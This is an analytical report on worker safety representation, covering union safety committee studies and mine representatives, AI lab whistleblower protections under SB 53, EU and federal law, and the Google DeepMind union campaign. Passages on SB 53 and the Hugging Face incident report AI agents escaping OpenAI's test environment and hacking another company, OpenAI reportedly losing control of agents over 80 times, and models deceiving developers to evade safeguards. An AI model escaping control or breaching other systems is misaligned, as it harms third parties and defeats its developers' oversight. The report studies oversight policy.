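The best-known figure in this field comes from *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (Reilly et al., 1995), which used a 1990 survey of British workplaces that asked about both injuries and safety arrangements. Reilly et al. sorted 432 private manufacturing plants into eight groups by how they handled safety, then adjusted for size, industry, region and workforce make-up. They estimated 10.6 injuries per 1,000 employees where management dealt with safety alone, and 5.7 fewer where plants had a safety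 committee whose employee members were all union appointees, a reduction of just over half.

Britain's Health and Safety Commission cited this result as evidence that workplaces with union safety representatives and joint committees had over 50% fewer injuries than those with no consultation. *The Union Effect*, a guide from the British union federation, the TUC, also relies on it. Both left out that committees with no union appointees did almost as well, with 4.9 fewer injuries per 1,000, and better than committees with some union appointees, with 3.4 fewer. Taken at face value, the figures supported committees more clearly than they supported unions. Reilly et al. argued that the law should require committees in non-union workplaces.

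The figures turned out to be unreliable. *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates* (Nichols, Walters and Tasiran, 2004) repeated the analysis on the same survey with a closely matching sample of 436 plants, and the effect largely disappeared. It estimated 5.1 injuries per 1,000 under management alone and 4.5 with an all-union committee, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Nichols and his colleagues blamed the original design, which used 42 variables to explain differences between only 432 plants. Two of the eight groups contained just 13 plants each, so small differences in classification could change the result.

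Nichols and colleagues then made a simpler comparison between management alone and any kind of joint arrangement. In the 1990 data, the injury rate was 2.9 per 1,000 under joint arrangements and 3.4 under management alone, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In a 1998 survey, which counted more kinds of injury, the difference was only 0.7 on a base of 16.3 and was not significant.

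They also tried to correct for the possibility that injuries and unions influence which plants have joint arrangements. With this correction, they predicted 26 injuries per 1,000 under joint arrangements and 36 without them, a large and significant difference. But both predictions are well above the 16 per 1,000 that manufacturing plants in the survey reported, so it is hard to give them much weight.

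Other researchers who used the 1998 survey disagreed. Litwin (2000), in *Trade Unions and Industrial Injury in Great Britain*, concluded that unions gravitate to accident-prone workplaces and then reduce injuries there, although Nichols and colleagues considered the method unconventional. Fenn and Ashby found more reported injuries and illnesses where workers had unions and committees. Nichols and colleagues concluded only that safety "should not be left to management alone".

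Researchers have nonetheless continued to cite the original study. *Safeguarding Workers* (Walters, Johnstone and colleagues, 2016) listed it among studies that found representatives improve injury rates, even though Walters had co-written the failed replication.

### Union and non-union coal mines

Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, had far more data and a way to investigate the reporting problem. The study covered about 2,600 underground coal mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010 and adjusted for factors including mine size, age, productivity, past injuries and penalties. Morantz looked separately at injuries that are easy to leave unreported, such as a sore shoulder, and "traumatic" injuries that are hard to hide, including amputations, fractures, burns and deaths.

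Union mines reported about 35% more non-traumatic injuries than comparable non-union mines, and about 15% more injuries in total. But they had roughly a quarter fewer traumatic injuries and about 65% fewer deaths. One would expect this pattern if unions made mines safer and also made miners more willing to report minor injuries. The pattern may explain why earlier studies that counted all injuries together found no benefit, or even apparent harm.

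The estimate for deaths is imprecise. The sample included 353 deaths, only 75 of them in union mines, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere between 29% and 83%. The estimate for traumatic injuries is more precise, with a range of 14% to 32%.

The benefit also varied with mine size and over time. In the largest quarter of mines, union mines had about 30% fewer traumatic injuries, while in the smallest quarter there was no reliable difference. Unionization made little difference before 1999 but was associated with a reduction of about a third afterwards. Morantz thinks training is the most promising explanation. The United Mine Workers of America, the main miners' union, put more money into training its safety committee members from the 1980s, and the results may have taken years to appear. One union official told Morantz that it can take a generation to "institutionalize a robust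 safety culture."

Union mines may have differed from non-union mines in ways that Morantz could not measure, such as the age, experience and pay of their miners. Most researchers believe that dangerous mines are more likely to unionise, which would make the true benefit larger than the estimate. But Morantz acknowledges that the true benefit could be smaller if companies that spend little on safety are also the best at defeating unions.

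In the 164 mines that gained or lost a union during the period, traumatic injuries were only about 10% lower when the mine had a union, a difference that could be due to chance. Deaths were still much lower. Morantz distrusts this comparison because at least half of these mines went through a major disruption, such as a temporary closure or a change of owner, around the time they gained or lost the union.

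The study also does not isolate the effect of safety representatives, because miners at non-union mines could designate one too, under the 1977 law that the CSB cited as a model. Morantz measured the effect of everything the union brought, including full-time safety staff and committees that could shut down a hazardous section of a mine under the main union contract. A law that gave workers only elected representatives might achieve much less.

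A state-level study also found that each additional percentage point of union membership went with a 2.8% lower rate of workplace deaths, according to a summary from the Scholars Strategy Network, an association of American academics. The study adjusted for each state's mix of industries and general attitude to regulation, but states differ in many other ways. The analysis cannot show what the unions did to prevent deaths.

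### Narrow union elections

American law offers a neater way to deal with selection, because workers usually gain a union by majority vote. A workplace where 51% vote in favour is probably much like one where 49% do, but only the first gets a union. If their safety records differ afterwards, the union is a likely cause.

Sojourner and Yang, in *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace-Safety Enforcement*, applied this approach to 31,052 workplaces that held union elections between 1985 and 2009, concentrating on those with close results. A union victory led to about 7 extra OSHA inspections a year per 1,000 workplaces, compared with an average of 30. All of the increase came from inspections that followed complaints. Union representatives were also 27 percentage points more likely to accompany inspectors. Inspectors cited more violations, and average penalties rose by $139 per workplace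 per year.

Sojourner and Yang found no detectable fall in injuries. Their estimate was a small increase that could be due to chance, and they put little trust in it because their records missed more than half of all workplace deaths and included injuries only where OSHA had investigated a death or catastrophe. The number of elections also changed abruptly at 50% of the vote, which suggests that companies or unions sometimes influenced very close results, but excluding the closest elections made little difference to the findings.

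*Labor Unions and Workplace Safety* (Li, Rohlin and Singleton, 2022) applied a similar method to better injury data and found that unions had no detectable effect on the average accident rate. It did find some improvement among workplaces with fewer than 2 cases per 100 full-time workers, so unions may have helped places that were already fairly safe.

These results are less encouraging than those from the coal mines, but the unions were also different. A union that has barely won its first election is often weak, and only about half of winning unions sign a contract. It would have little of the safety organisation that the miners' union had built over decades. More complete reporting at the newly unionised workplaces could also have hidden a real fall in injuries. The safest conclusion is that winning an election leads to more frequent inspections, but nobody has shown that this alone makes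 the average workplace safer.

### Finland's experiment with worker representation

In 1991, Finland gave workers at firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation on company boards or advisory councils. Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2025), in *Voice at Work*, compared changes at these firms with changes at firms outside the reform over the same period. Labour productivity rose, which fits the idea that the reform helped workers and managers share information. Firms also dismissed fewer workers during the recession that followed. But workers were no less likely to quit, although one might have expected fewer to leave if their jobs had become much better.

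In an earlier version of the paper, Harju and colleagues reported at most small improvements in workers' health. A second reform in 2008, which introduced shop-floor representation, had similarly limited effects.

This is only indirect evidence about safety representatives. Board members seldom deal with specific hazards, and Finnish workers already had strong unions, so the reforms may have added little. Still, the findings are a reason not to assume that a formal right to be heard will transform working conditions.

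### What mine representatives do about fatal risks

There are too few disasters to study statistically, so the next best approach is to check whether representatives work on the hazards that cause them. Researchers can do this for the coal mines of Queensland, Australia, because representatives and government inspectors must report each of their inspections in writing. In *Safeguarding Workers*, Walters and colleagues examined 1,165 of these reports from 19 mines, written between 1984 and 2013. They also interviewed 23 current and former representatives and a senior inspector.

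Queensland has two levels of representative. Miners elect up to two of their colleagues at each mine. After a ballot, the miners' union also appoints and pays up to three full-time industry representatives, who can enter any coal mine in the state. Both can suspend dangerous operations, but the law forbids them to "unnecessarily impede production" or use their powers for anything except safety.

Over 90% of the Queensland representatives' inspections considered at least one hazard known to kill miners, such as fire, flooding or a rockfall. The British offshore representatives, by contrast, felt able to raise only minor matters. Only 24 of the Queensland industry representatives' reports, about 5%, mentioned a suspension of work, and most suspensions affected a single area or machine. All but one concerned a fatal risk. Walters and colleagues found no evidence that government inspectors had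 judged any of the representatives' notices irresponsible.

This evidence should ease fears that workers would use stop-work authority to gain leverage in bargaining, but it is weaker evidence that safety representatives prevent disasters. The union funded the research and supplied the records, and the researchers could not link the representatives' activity to accident rates. They concluded that representatives had kept some dangerous situations from escalating, but it is hard to know what would have happened otherwise.

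Some official inquiries have found the case for Queensland's system persuasive. In 2010, explosions at New Zealand's Pike River coal mine killed 29 men. According to Caruana's *Pike report draws attention to Qld safety roles*, the inquiry recommended that New Zealand follow Queensland's model, in which worker and union representatives have equal power to close an operation in immediate danger. Queensland's own mining companies were less enthusiastic, and their industry body was then asking the state to bring its safety rules into line with those of New South Wales and a proposed national framework.

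New South Wales has since allowed another comparison, because its coal mines kept both site and industry representatives, while its metal mines lost their industry representatives in 2004 and had to replace site representatives with a more general type in 2013. *Guardians of Mine Safety* (Quinlan, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) examined the results using incident records and interviews with 48 people, including miners, representatives and union officials. Coal miners said their system worked well. Metal miners described serious hazards that had gone unresolved for years, and their representatives could not recall being told that a government inspector was coming. Recent trends in serious injuries were also less favourable in metal mines.

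The two kinds of mine have different hazards and histories, so the loss of representatives may not explain the gap. Mining unions also commissioned this report and identified the people to interview, and Quinlan and Walters had also worked on the Queensland study. The interviews are most convincing on how representation fails, because the metal miners' complaints closely resemble those of British offshore workers, some of whom were moved to other tasks by managers after stopping a job.

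### Conditions for success

Earlier studies had linked successful representation to managers who share information early, give representatives time for their work and respond to what they find. *Cooperation or resistance?* (Walters, Quinlan and colleagues, 2016) reports that representatives in Queensland's mines had little of this support, and that many of the mining companies were openly hostile to unions. The representatives coped by keeping safety separate from disputes over pay and by staying strictly within their legal powers. Management commitment is therefore valuable but may not be essential if representatives have enough support from elsewhere.

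In Queensland, much of that support came from the full-time industry representatives. Site representatives could phone them for advice at any hour and call them in if a manager would not listen. One said, "without them we can't survive". Industry representatives are also harder to intimidate because the mine does not employ them. Most of the people Quinlan and colleagues interviewed wanted unions to pay these representatives' salaries, so that workers would see them as independent. Despite this support, some Queensland miners were still afraid and approached their representative only away from the mine. Contract workers were the most afraid.

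Training is another condition. Queensland requires site representatives to have qualifications in risk management and safety investigations, as well as mining experience. Industry representatives need a certificate that qualifies people for senior or supervisory jobs in a mine. A lack of such expertise may be one reason British offshore representatives achieved less.

Representatives also need a regulator that will act on what they report. If a Queensland mine does not fix an inadequate safety system, the representative must tell a government inspector, who is obliged to investigate. The American election studies suggest that unions also help inspectors, by bringing them to workplaces they might not otherwise visit. But contact between representatives and inspectors can be inconsistent even in a strong system, and only a third of the Queensland inspectors' reports mentioned that a site representative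 was present.

These conditions tend to occur together, so it is difficult to say which matters most. The mines with the best-trained representatives also had strong unions and inspectors who specialised in mining. No study has tested what happens when a government provides one of these without the others, for example by training representatives in an industry with almost no union members.

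## Reporting AI risks from inside a lab: OpenAI's exit agreements and the laws that followed

AI labs have almost no union members either, but governments have not tried to give lab employees safety representatives. Lawmakers have instead concentrated on protecting individual employees who report a danger. Much of their interest grew out of a 2024 dispute over the exit agreements that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign.

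### The exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI for two years, mainly on forecasting, and resigned in April 2024 because he thought the company was putting speed ahead of safety. OpenAI's exit agreement contained a non-disparagement clause, which forbade criticising the company. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, reports that the clause lasted for life and that signatories could not reveal it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and later broke the terms, risked losing vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned as part of their pay.

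A company that wants a departing employee to stay silent usually offers extra money, but OpenAI threatened to take back what its employees had already earned. Offshore workers who spoke up feared losing their next trip, while an OpenAI employee could lose several years of past earnings, even after leaving.

Kokotajlo refused to sign. He wrote on the web forum LessWrong on 11 May that the equity was about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets valued it at $1.7 to $2 million. He wanted to remain free to criticise the company, although a confidentiality agreement from when he joined still bound him.

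On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms in Vox. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He apologised and said he had not known about the provisions for taking back equity, but Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on them. OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and promised to release former employees from it, except where the clause bound both sides.

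AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed these agreements, but only five have said publicly that OpenAI released them. The others may have seen no reason to announce it. OpenAI's retreat was also voluntary and did not change the law that had let it write the clause, so another lab could still have offered its staff the same terms.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI, including four current employees, who all signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

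It asked AI companies to accept four principles. They would stop using or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks. They would set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They would support a culture of open criticism. And they would not retaliate against employees who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other ways of reporting them had failed.

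The fourth principle is the most demanding for a company, because it lets an employee decide when the other routes have failed. An employee who judges badly could reveal secrets that help a competitor or a hostile government. But without this principle, a company that ignores a warning can also stop anyone else from hearing it.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. The spokesperson also pointed to an anonymous hotline that had opened two months earlier. Daniel Ziegler, one of the signatories, told CNN that outsiders could hardly tell how seriously the company took its safety commitments. The letter's signatories wanted to be able to speak without being punished, which British offshore workers had also found hard to secure. The letter did not ask for elected representatives, a right to inspect or a power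 to halt work.

In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, that the company's non-disclosure agreements broke federal whistleblower law. Five senators then wrote to Altman about the agreements. The SEC has not disclosed whether it acted.

### Dangers that break no law

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough, because these focus on illegal activity and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. A technician who reports a missed valve test at a chemical plant can usually point to the rule that required the test. In 2024, a researcher who thought a model might escape its test environment would have struggled to name any American law the lab was breaking.

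British law has less of a gap, because it can protect disclosures about dangers to health and safety even if no one has broken the law. Google DeepMind's staff in London could already rely on this. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) pointed out to experts advising the state on AI policy that some American laws take a similar approach. Federal employees may report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Railway workers may report a hazardous condition, and Illinois protects employees generally when they report serious public dangers.

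California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, had a narrower rule. Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code protects any employee who reports a violation of a law or regulation, either inside the company or to a government agency. An employee who reported a danger that broke no law had no equivalent protection.

The Californian experts' draft seemed to suggest filling the gap by protecting reports of risky conduct that broke a company's own policies. Bullock and Arnold objected that this would give labs a reason to write weaker policies, which would be harder to break. They preferred a test based on how serious and likely the danger was. They also wanted a secure government hotline, because officials with no procedure for handling a technical warning might fail to act on it.

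### What the labs now publish

OpenAI published its internal reporting policy in October 2024 and revised it in January 2026. Employees can raise concerns with their manager, human resources, or the compliance and legal teams, or through an anonymous hotline called the Integrity Line. OpenAI (2026) says in the notice accompanying the revision that its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and that some issues may also go to the board's audit committee. The policy forbids retaliation and recognises employees' right to approach government bodies, including the SEC and California's attorney general. It still forbids employees to reveal trade secrets unless the law protects the disclosure.

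AIWI found several weaknesses in this policy. The promise not to retaliate may not be legally binding. It is unclear how independent investigators are of the legal department, human resources and executives, so an employee who suspects that executives are ignoring a risk may be reporting it to people who work for those executives. The company might also use attorney-client privilege to keep an investigation's findings out of a later lawsuit.

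In January 2026, OpenAI was the only major AI company whose full whistleblowing policy was public, although Anthropic had shared details of its own and promised to publish it. That month, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded companies in its AI Safety Index on whether their secrecy agreements could block safety reports. Anthropic received 10 out of 10 for stating explicitly that its agreements could not. OpenAI and Google received 7, though Google DeepMind's non-disparagement clause has since become an issue in its staff's union campaign. Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, received zero because they had disclosed no such protection.

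These grades measure what companies publish, which may differ from how they treat their staff. The Future of Life Institute also found no public reports of whistleblowing or retaliation at DeepSeek or Z.ai. Staff there may have had nothing to report, or they may be afraid to speak up.

Secrecy agreements can also restrict people long after they leave. A British MP said that Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, faced a $50,000 penalty each time she broke an order not to disparage Meta. Meta says she signed the agreement voluntarily and must keep to it.

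### California's SB 53

California was the first state to write protections specifically for frontier AI staff. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a law firm's summary, explains that the act covers developers whose models take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

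The law protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include deaths or injuries from a loss of control over a model, and a model using deception to get around its developer's safeguards in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. The law would clearly cover someone who tests models for dangerous abilities and would not cover a sales manager, but many engineers could not be sure whether it covers them.

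These employees may report a violation of the Act or a danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists.

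Employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague who has the power to investigate. The Act does not protect disclosures to journalists or independent researchers.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must give anyone who makes a report monthly updates on its investigation and any action taken. Every quarter, it must summarise reports and responses for its officers and directors, excluding any officer or director whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages, a court order and legal fees. No contract or company rule may prevent a disclosure that the Act protects, so a lab can no longer use an exit agreement to stop a safety researcher from warning the attorney general.

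In July 2026, hundreds of experimental AI agents got out of OpenAI's test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Months earlier, two employees had told executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing, according to a letter from House Democrats described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). To meet the thresholds for going to the attorney general instead, those employees would have needed safety-related jobs and reasonable cause to believe that poor monitoring could lead to a catastrophe. A warning that agents might break into another company's servers would probably not have been enough, unless the employees could explain how the damage might reach $1 billion.

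### Whether the protection is an illusion

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), an investigation for the San Francisco Public Press, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of eligible employees and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Restricting protection by job is hard to justify on safety grounds, because the first person to notice a fault may be an infrastructure engineer reading logs. An engineer who is unsure whether the law covers them may also stay quiet, even if a court would have decided that it did.

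The Act's defenders have a better case than this suggests. Before 2026, staff at private Californian companies had no specific protection for reporting dangers that broke no law. The Act now protects the people most likely to understand the worst of those dangers. The older section 1102.5 still protects every employee who reports a breach of the law, and this matters more now because SB 53 requires labs, among other new duties, to publish a safety framework and follow it. A sales manager who learns that the lab is ignoring its framework can report that under the older law. Anthropic also endorsed the bill before it passed, which suggests that at least one lab found the requirements acceptable.

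"Illusion" therefore seems too strong for a safety researcher who fears a catastrophe. It is more accurate for an engineer outside the safety teams, or for anyone worried about a serious danger that breaks no law and would harm fewer than 50 people. A refinery worker could reasonably object to a rule that let them report a faulty valve only if it threatened more than 50 people.

### The European Union

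The European Union bases its whistleblower protection on breaches of the law, but it has regulated far more of what labs do. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Employees can report a failure to do any of these things as a breach, so they have less need for a separate rule covering dangers that break no law.

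The European AI Office, which supervises these providers, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a provider can use it to report suspected breaches anonymously, in any official EU language, and to receive follow-up questions through an encrypted inbox. The tool offered confidentiality from the start, but people who used it did not have full legal protection against retaliation until 2 August 2026, when the EU's Whistleblower Directive began to apply to breaches of the AI Act.

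The Directive covers many more people than SB 53. It protects employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, trainees, job applicants and former workers, as long as they learned of the breach through work and had reasonable grounds to believe it was true. They can report within the company or directly to an authority. They may also go public if neither responds adequately in time, or if they have reason to believe the public faces imminent danger. This rule on going public is fairly close to the fourth principle of the "Right to Warn" letter.

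Whoever receives a report must generally acknowledge it within seven days and give feedback within three months. If a worker is penalized after reporting, the employer has to prove that it had another reason. National law determines compensation and fines, so these vary between countries.

The main limitation is geographical, because most frontier lab employees work in the United States or Britain. A researcher in San Francisco can send the AI Office a report about a model on sale in Europe, but would probably have to rely on American law to challenge a dismissal.

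According to the Future of Life Institute, the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act also lists annual reminders about a company's whistleblower policy as an example of a healthy risk culture. Workers cannot use a protection they have never heard of, but a reminder is easy to send and does not show that the company would treat a whistleblower well.

### New York and the federal bill

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, but it has no whistleblower provisions. Employees rely instead on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which protects current and former employees and some independent contractors who report a legal violation or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to a supervisor or public body.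 They usually have to try to alert the employer before going to a public body. A court can order reinstatement and back pay, and add punitive damages for deliberate retaliation.

An ordinary engineer may therefore have more protection under New York's general employment law than under California's AI-specific law. In New York, the danger does not need to threaten 50 people, and the engineer's job title does not matter.

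Congress has considered a similar national standard. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), a paper by supporters of the bill, describes what the bill would do and recommends changes. The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report violations of federal law connected with AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Reports could go to a manager with authority to act, the US attorney general, a regulator or any member of Congress.

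The remedies would be stronger than those in many employment laws. A worker would have to show only that the report was a contributing factor in the retaliation, and could win reinstatement, double back pay with interest, other compensation and legal costs. Employers could not make workers sign away these rights or force them into private arbitration.

Gitau and colleagues say the phrase about failing to respond appropriately has no precedent in federal whistleblower law and could make employees prove both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly. A lab could cite almost any response, however superficial, as proof that the employee had no protection. Giving a company a chance to fix a problem first has some merit, but a clearer rule could do that by setting a deadline for its reply.

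The bill also doesn't cover people at independent testing organisations who examine a lab's models, and it doesn't mention equity. Courts have not settled whether employees can recover unvested equity, and Kokotajlo stood to lose equity worth far more than his salary. Double back pay would be modest compensation for someone whose shares were worth millions. The bill's protection against retaliation does not extend to immigration status either, so a foreign researcher whose visa depends on their employer would still have a strong reason to keep quiet.

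In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes this as their best chance of a vote. The protections were still only proposals in late August. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on a separate plan to override state AI laws for three years. Depending on how Congress worded such a law, staff in California could lose SB 53's protections before they had much chance to use them.

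### Two disputes over dismissals

There are few public signs that lab employees have used the new legal channels. Some who resigned in 2026 raised their concerns publicly instead. SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymised information each year about the reports received, starting in 2027, but a low number would be hard to interpret, just as a low count of work stoppages on an oil platform is.

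California's attorney general could use more information from inside the labs. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under its unfair competition and nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. It also alleges that the company admitted it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are one side's allegations, but if they are accurate, the state might have learned more from a single well-informed employee than from its subpoenas.

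A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell whether a dismissal is retaliation. In January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive, weeks after she had objected to a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to those concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove the dismissal was retaliation, which may discourage other employees from speaking up.

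The timing alone cannot settle the matter. Someone who raises a genuine concern may also have broken a workplace rule, and an employer may use a real complaint about them as a pretext. SB 53 would probably not have helped her even if she was right, because the concerns she reportedly raised were far from meeting its definition of a catastrophe.

Gitau and colleagues propose that the law should presume retaliation whenever an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer proves otherwise. This would make cases with suspicious timing easier to bring. It might also encourage employees who expect to be fired for misconduct to file a report first, so courts would need to let employers rebut the presumption with reasonable evidence.

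In the second dispute, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in autumn 2026. The company said they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. OpenAI had reportedly checked their personal phones and found they had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

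Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an independent evaluator the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI reasoning understandable to humans, said he was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email because of an IT error and reported it within minutes. These accounts come from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece openly critical of OpenAI. Koch notes that the firings came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord promising to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

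OpenAI has not published the evidence that would show who is right. A lab needs to control its secrets, and disappearing messages make it harder to check what someone shared, although people also use them for ordinary privacy. But even if the researchers' account is true, the new laws would give them little help, because METR and Redwood are private organisations. Talking to them is not a protected disclosure under SB 53 and would not be under the federal bill. These laws are written for workers who report a danger to a manager or an official, but labs increasingly rely on outside evaluators to look for dangers.

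Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked what the researchers had shared and why that justified firing them, whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and whether it would promise not to fire whistleblowers. Constantin reports that they wanted answers by 13 November. Unlike the state's subpoenas, a letter from individual members of Congress does not oblige a company to reply.

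### What a protected disclosure lacks

A safety representative on a British offshore platform has standing access to information and can inspect the site or read the safety case without first suspecting a problem. A whistleblower can report only what they already know, usually from their own job, and a lab may treat looking for more as a breach of its security rules.

Representation also continues after a representative leaves, because colleagues can elect a replacement. After OpenAI fired Korbak, it could choose someone else to deal with METR, but his colleagues had no right to choose anyone. An anonymous reporter may find it even harder to follow up, because repeatedly raising the same problem in meetings could reveal their identity.

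SB 53's monthly updates and the EU's three-month limit give whistleblowers some right to hear back. But a company can meet SB 53's requirement by describing what it has done, without explaining why it rejected the employee's advice. A Norwegian representative who gets an unsatisfactory answer can take the matter to the safety committee or the inspectorate. According to the House letter, OpenAI's executives told the two employees who warned them about poor monitoring that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The employees had no committee where they could challenge that answer.

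## The union campaign at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's staff in London are campaigning for what would be the first recognised union at a frontier lab. They mainly want to limit the military use of Google's AI, and their published demands do not include safety representatives. But under British law, a recognised union may appoint safety representatives even if the employer recognises it only for pay negotiations. If the campaign succeeds, a frontier lab could get its first safety representatives as a side effect.

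### The request and the refusal

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI in drone operations. Google gave up the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It quietly removed the promise from its website in February 2025, as Nolan recounts in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026). The union drive began that month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of reporting by WIRED.

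In late April 2026, Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 employees signed an open letter against the deal. A Google spokeswoman said the company was proud to support national security and remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

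On 5 May, the London staff asked management to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Only existing CWU members had voted, and 98% of them backed the request, so several news outlets' reports that DeepMind's workers had voted to unionise are misleading. Google said there had been "no vote to unionize", and Nolan confirms that staff in general had not voted. *Google AI Workers in UK Vote to Unionise* (Carroll, 2026) dates the vote to April, but *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (Communication Workers Union, 2026) dates it to May. The union's statement gives no turnout, so the result is weak evidence of what the rest of the office thought.

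The size of the group is uncertain too. Nolan reports about 1,000 staff, and Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports at least 1,000. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports 1,200 after interviewing two of the union's supporters. Rounding may explain some of the difference. But Bot Mutiny describes the group as about 1,000 people in "product-focused roles", a definition that might exclude some of the researchers who test models for dangerous abilities.

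Google had 10 working days to answer the letter and replied on the last day, 19 May. It declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered to meet them through Acas, the state-backed service that mediates workplace disputes. This opened 20 working days for talks, which the two sides could agree to extend, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026).

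The talks failed. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, told WIRED that management had sent the matter to human resources staff, who treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides. Both accounts may be accurate, because the law requires very little of an employer at this stage.

### Sofia Liguori and the lifetime clause

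Two DeepMind researchers resigned in October over the company's military work, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). One was Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had taken part in the union campaign. She had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids more efficiently, and she objected to Google's contracts with the US and Israeli militaries. The day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday, as Biddle reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026).

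A non-disparagement clause in her contract forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life. She told the BBC she had decided to ignore it, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Colleagues then checked their own contracts and found similar clauses. Dozens of them joined an internal discussion, where some compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*. Staff doubted that Google could or would enforce it, but one told the Washington Post that "the reason is to basically intimidate people" (quoted in Wilkins, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, 2026).

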